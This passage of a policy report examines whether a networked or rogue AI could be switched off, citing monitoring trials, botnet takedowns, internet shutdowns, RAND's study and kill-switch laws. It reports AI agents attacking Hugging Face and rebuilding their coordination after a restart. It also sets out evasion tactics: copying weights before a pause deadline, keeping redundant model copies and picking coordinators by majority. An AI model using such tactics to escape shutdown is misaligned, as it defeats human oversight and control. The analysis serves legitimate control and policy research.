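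These results cover models released up to October 2025. Judging by their titles, none of AISI's posts up to 26 October 2026 reports a newer self-replication result, but some report related findings. AISI found that the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete was doubling every few months, faster than before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from beginning to end. Models in late 2026 may well be better at gaining and keeping access to computers than those of 2025, but nobody has published a test that shows whether they are.

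If a developer has published a model's weights, the model can run on other people's machines without having to escape. According to AISI, the leading open-weight models of mid-2026 matched the hacking skills of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If Amodei's estimate were right and the gap stayed at 4 to 7 months, anyone could download a model with the abilities he fears sometime between July 2027 and April 2028. No provider could revoke access to that model, so anyone trying to stop it would have to find the machines running it.

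## Could a networked intelligence be switched off?

To stop a networked AI, people have to find the machines it uses and reach somebody who can turn them off. The difficulty depends mainly on how many people and companies control those machines. The times in this table are rough estimates based on past cases.

| Where the system runs | Who can stop it | Time needed once someone has noticed | What else might stop |
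|---|---|---|---|
| One provider's cloud | The provider | Minutes to days | Very little if staff can single out the system, or a whole service if they can't |
| Several providers in different countries | Each provider, on its own machines; courts and governments | Days to weeks | Other customers' work at each provider |
| Hijacked machines | Their owners, internet providers, software suppliers and police | Months, and some machines may stay infected for years | Little if people remove the program from each machine, a great deal if they disconnect whole networks |

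### Inside one provider's cloud

A cloud company's staff can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre, and block one network address or many, as Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) explain in *AI Kill Switches*. A narrower measure does less harm to other customers, but staff have to know exactly what to stop.

Noticing a problem can take much longer than ordering a shutdown. OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack on Hugging Face with its own agents. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) describes the procedure OpenAI has since introduced, in which an AI monitor reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI says its present monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but OpenAI already knew what to look for. Anthropic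 tried its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks designed to be hard to catch. The monitor missed half of them in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

Thirty minutes may also be too long. Sending 500 GB of weights, the size of Kimi K2.6, would take 28 minutes at the speed given earlier for the public internet between regions. A system that could read its own weights and had rented a machine elsewhere might copy itself there before the deadline, unless the provider limited outgoing data. An agent that calls a model elsewhere has to move only a small program, which takes seconds.

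In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) describe cutting the electricity as the last of six measures, after monitoring, voluntary disconnection, shutting down the model, closing the data centre and forcing network companies to disconnect it. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. Colgan and colleagues also conclude that if a company refused to act, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut its power quickly. They would probably have to go to court first.

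### Across several providers and countries

An agent might arrange to run on another cloud company's hardware. That company could turn the agent off, but it might not know that it should. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technologies, slightly overstates the problem when he argues in Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that there would then be "no one to turn you off".

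Colgan and colleagues give an example in which everyone involved lacks something they would need to shut down an AI agent. A medium-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for hacking work and runs it as an agent on rented space in a shared data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, creates new logins for itself and sends the firm false records of what it is doing. The model's developer has no control over the adapted agent or its hardware, and the firm notices nothing wrong.

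Even when all the providers know about the system, they have to act at nearly the same time. Suppose a system has copies at five providers, and each provider has an independent 90 per cent chance of removing its copy within a day. The chance that all five succeed is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59 per cent. A surviving copy with money could rent more machines and start again.

Governments would also have to agree on what was happening. In *Infinite Potential*, the American research organisation RAND describes an exercise it ran in which people playing the US president's security advisers responded to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue agents. They found that the international response would depend on establishing who or what was responsible.

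### On hijacked machines

Police and technology companies have long dismantled botnets. In October 2020 Microsoft obtained a US court order against TrickBot, a botnet that criminals used to spread ransomware. Microsoft identified 69 central servers and disabled 62. The operators tried to add 59 more, and Microsoft disabled 58 of those. TrickBot lost 94 per cent of its known servers within days but kept operating for more than a year.

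Police from eight countries had more success with Emotet in January 2021. They took over its servers, then used the botnet's update channel to send infected computers a file that removed the malware. But people who could rebuild it were still free, and Emotet returned ten months later, partly through computers infected with TrickBot.

Botnets without central servers are harder to take over. In the GameOver Zeus botnet, infected machines passed commands to one another. To take it over in 2014, investigators had to put false entries in the machines' lists of neighbours so that the machines connected to the investigators' computers instead. Criminals released a new version within weeks.

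A group of AI agents might recover faster than these criminals did. OpenAI's agents had new message boards within about a day of the restart in July. But a botnet that relies on models running elsewhere has a weak point that ordinary malware lacks. By the earlier estimate, 10,000 agents on about three racks could direct ten million hijacked devices. Investigators who found those racks could shut down the agents without cleaning the devices. The devices would still carry malware, which another operator could take over.

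### What happens to the pieces

The effect of disconnecting part of a system depends on how the system divides its work. A model with its layers spread over eight sites stops if it loses any one site, because generating each token requires all the layers. If a cut in the network leaves four sites on each side, neither half can generate text. To continue, the system needs another machine with the missing layers, and it has to process the conversation again to replace the lost working memory.

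Spare copies of the layers make such a model tougher. Suppose that investigators manage to disconnect half of its machines, chosen at random:

| Machines that hold each of the eight stages | Chance that a complete model survives |
|---|---|
| One | (1/2)<sup>8</sup> = 0.4% |
| Three | (7/8)<sup>8</sup> = 34% |

Full copies of a model can run without one another. Removing half of them halves the amount of work they can do but doesn't make the rest less capable. However, copies that lose contact can end up following different plans. For example, the copies might agree on Monday to move to a new provider on Friday. If a network cut on Tuesday isolates a third of them, that third may still move, even if the others cancel the plan on Wednesday.

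The isolated copies can't receive a shutdown command either. Anyone who disconnects a site to contain an AI therefore needs another way to shut down the copies still running there, such as sending someone to the building.

A group of agents that loses its only coordinator keeps most of its ability but lacks direction for a while. After the chief coordinators of the Hugging Face attack stopped running, work on the attack fell sharply, partly for lack of results, but a new coordinator was active the next day. Removing a coordinator therefore gives defenders some time to deal with the remaining agents, perhaps a day in a case like the July attack. If cutting network connections splits the group, each part may appoint its own coordinator, and the two may give conflicting orders. A rule that only a majority can appoint a coordinator would prevent this.

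### When governments cut off a country

On the night of 27 January 2011, Egypt's internet providers withdrew about 3,500 routes on government orders, most of them within half an hour, and nearly the whole country went offline. One provider, whose customers included the stock exchange, stayed connected for several more days, and some Egyptians reached foreign providers by telephone modem. Service returned after five days. The OECD estimated the direct cost at 90 million dollars or more.

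Iran's internet shutdown of November 2019 took about a day to complete and reduced connections to around 5 per cent of their usual level, according to the monitoring group NetBlocks. Iran's domestic network kept working, so some banks and government services could still operate. AI agents inside the country could also have kept exchanging messages over that network.

Even if a shutdown left only a little network capacity, agents already in place could still coordinate. A connection of one gigabit a second cut to 5 per cent of its capacity could carry about 6 MB a second, enough for over 15,000 instructions of 100 tokens each. Sending 500 GB of model weights would take 22 hours instead of a little over an hour, so the spread of a large model would slow considerably.

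### RAND's study of a worldwide shutdown

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers the extreme case. Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and is an imminent threat to humanity and to the US government. He looks only at measures that the United States could take quickly, alone and with worldwide effect, so he leaves out cutting the power to particular data centres. He examines three ways to shut down the internet:

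1. **Withdraw the routes.** The largest network companies could all stop announcing their routes, which would make most of the internet unreachable. The US government would need control of nearly all these companies at once, and many are foreign. An AI might also make new routes through smaller networks.
2. **Disable the name system.** This system translates names, such as a website's, into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have headquarters in the United States. Stored records would keep most names working for about a day. But people need names much more than programs do, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
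3. **Disconnect the cables.** There are over 1,000 exchanges where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Private links and satellites would remain, and Vermeer thinks a complete disconnection would be physically impossible in a useful time.

He gives no figure for the damage but expects massive economic harm, with failures in finance, public safety and infrastructure control. None of these methods would remove the AI from the machines it already occupied. People would have to do that separately, without the internet to organise the work.

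The study's other options look no better. Nuclear explosions in space could damage electronics on the ground, but each would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the earth's land would take about 150 of them. Buildings might shield the computers, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack. Vermeer also considers programs that would hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. He thinks these are relatively more likely to work, but they don't exist yet, and people might lose control of them too. He concludes that prevention and advance planning matter most.

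Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI*, which discusses the study, accepts that there are too many cables to cut off the internet worldwide. It adds that suspected sabotage has disrupted service on islands near Taiwan and in the Arctic, so cutting cables can isolate places with few connections.

Vermeer's pessimism depends heavily on his assumption that the AI is already nearly everywhere. He accepts that local measures would be better when people can identify specific targets. Colgan and colleagues consider such a case, a moderately dangerous system on known hardware, where the obstacles are mostly legal and organisational.

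### What the law asks of cloud providers

Several proposals would prepare cloud providers by making them check who their customers are, report very large uses and keep the means to stop those uses. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and report when those customers trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. A year later President Trump revoked the order that had called for the reports.

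A rule on rented computing followed in November 2026, with a different purpose. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau, Russia or about 20 other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chip exporters are expected to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers' ownership. Data centres that already provide such companies with computing power above the rule's limit have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

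The limit is 12 million units of processing performance, calculated by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, so the limit equals about 750 H100s. By the earlier estimate for Kimi K2.6, that many chips could run about 15,000 agents, roughly 20 times the number that joined the July attack. The rule may keep Chinese companies from training large models on rented chips, but it was not designed to detect a rogue group of agents, and it doesn't cover a typical American or European customer.

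The rule may also face a legal challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export. The department had also supported a bill to extend its powers. The House of Representatives passed that bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

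Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down any AI system that cost over 100 million dollars to train and earned at least 500 million the year before. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order could pay 20 million dollars a day. The bill was still in committee in late November. It might not have covered the July attack, which began in an internal test with an unreleased model. Developers also cannot shut down copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines.

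A bill before the British Parliament in 2026 would bring most data centres that use a megawatt or more under cybersecurity regulation. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, some members wanted to add an emergency power to close data centres, make equipment and drills compulsory, and let operators challenge the decision in court. The government resisted a similar amendment in the House of Lords, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" (quoted in Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*). In October it proposed its own clause instead. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes the clause as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

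### Privacy, cost and migration

A provider can measure a customer's chips, hours and network traffic without reading any private data. But until somebody reads what they write, 700 agents planning an attack may look much like 700 agents planning holidays. By the same estimate, the reporting limit would have to be about 35 H100s to include a group of that size. Many universities and small companies use that much, so the provider would have to report a lot of innocent work.

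Checks also cost money, and mistaken shutdowns could cost far more. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) warns that cloud companies have spent nearly twenty years building procedures on the understanding that renting out computing is not an export. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio argues in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that businesses could lose important processes if a model they depend on suddenly became unavailable. Customers in Europe also worry that the US government could cut off American clouds. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* cites a survey in which 74 per cent of respondents feared losing access to services.

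Customers may move to countries with looser rules, as has happened with chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on exports to China, and Chinese companies could rent computing in those countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

Migration is a weaker objection for very large systems. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so duties on them would cover most of it wherever the data centres were. A 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, would go further by building the control into the chips, which would stop working without a valid licence. Scribner reports that the center thinks existing versions of this technology need better protection against tampering, and that countries with access to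 advanced chips would have to coordinate. The rule would still not affect the millions of chips already sold without such a lock, and a group the size of July's needs only a few dozen.
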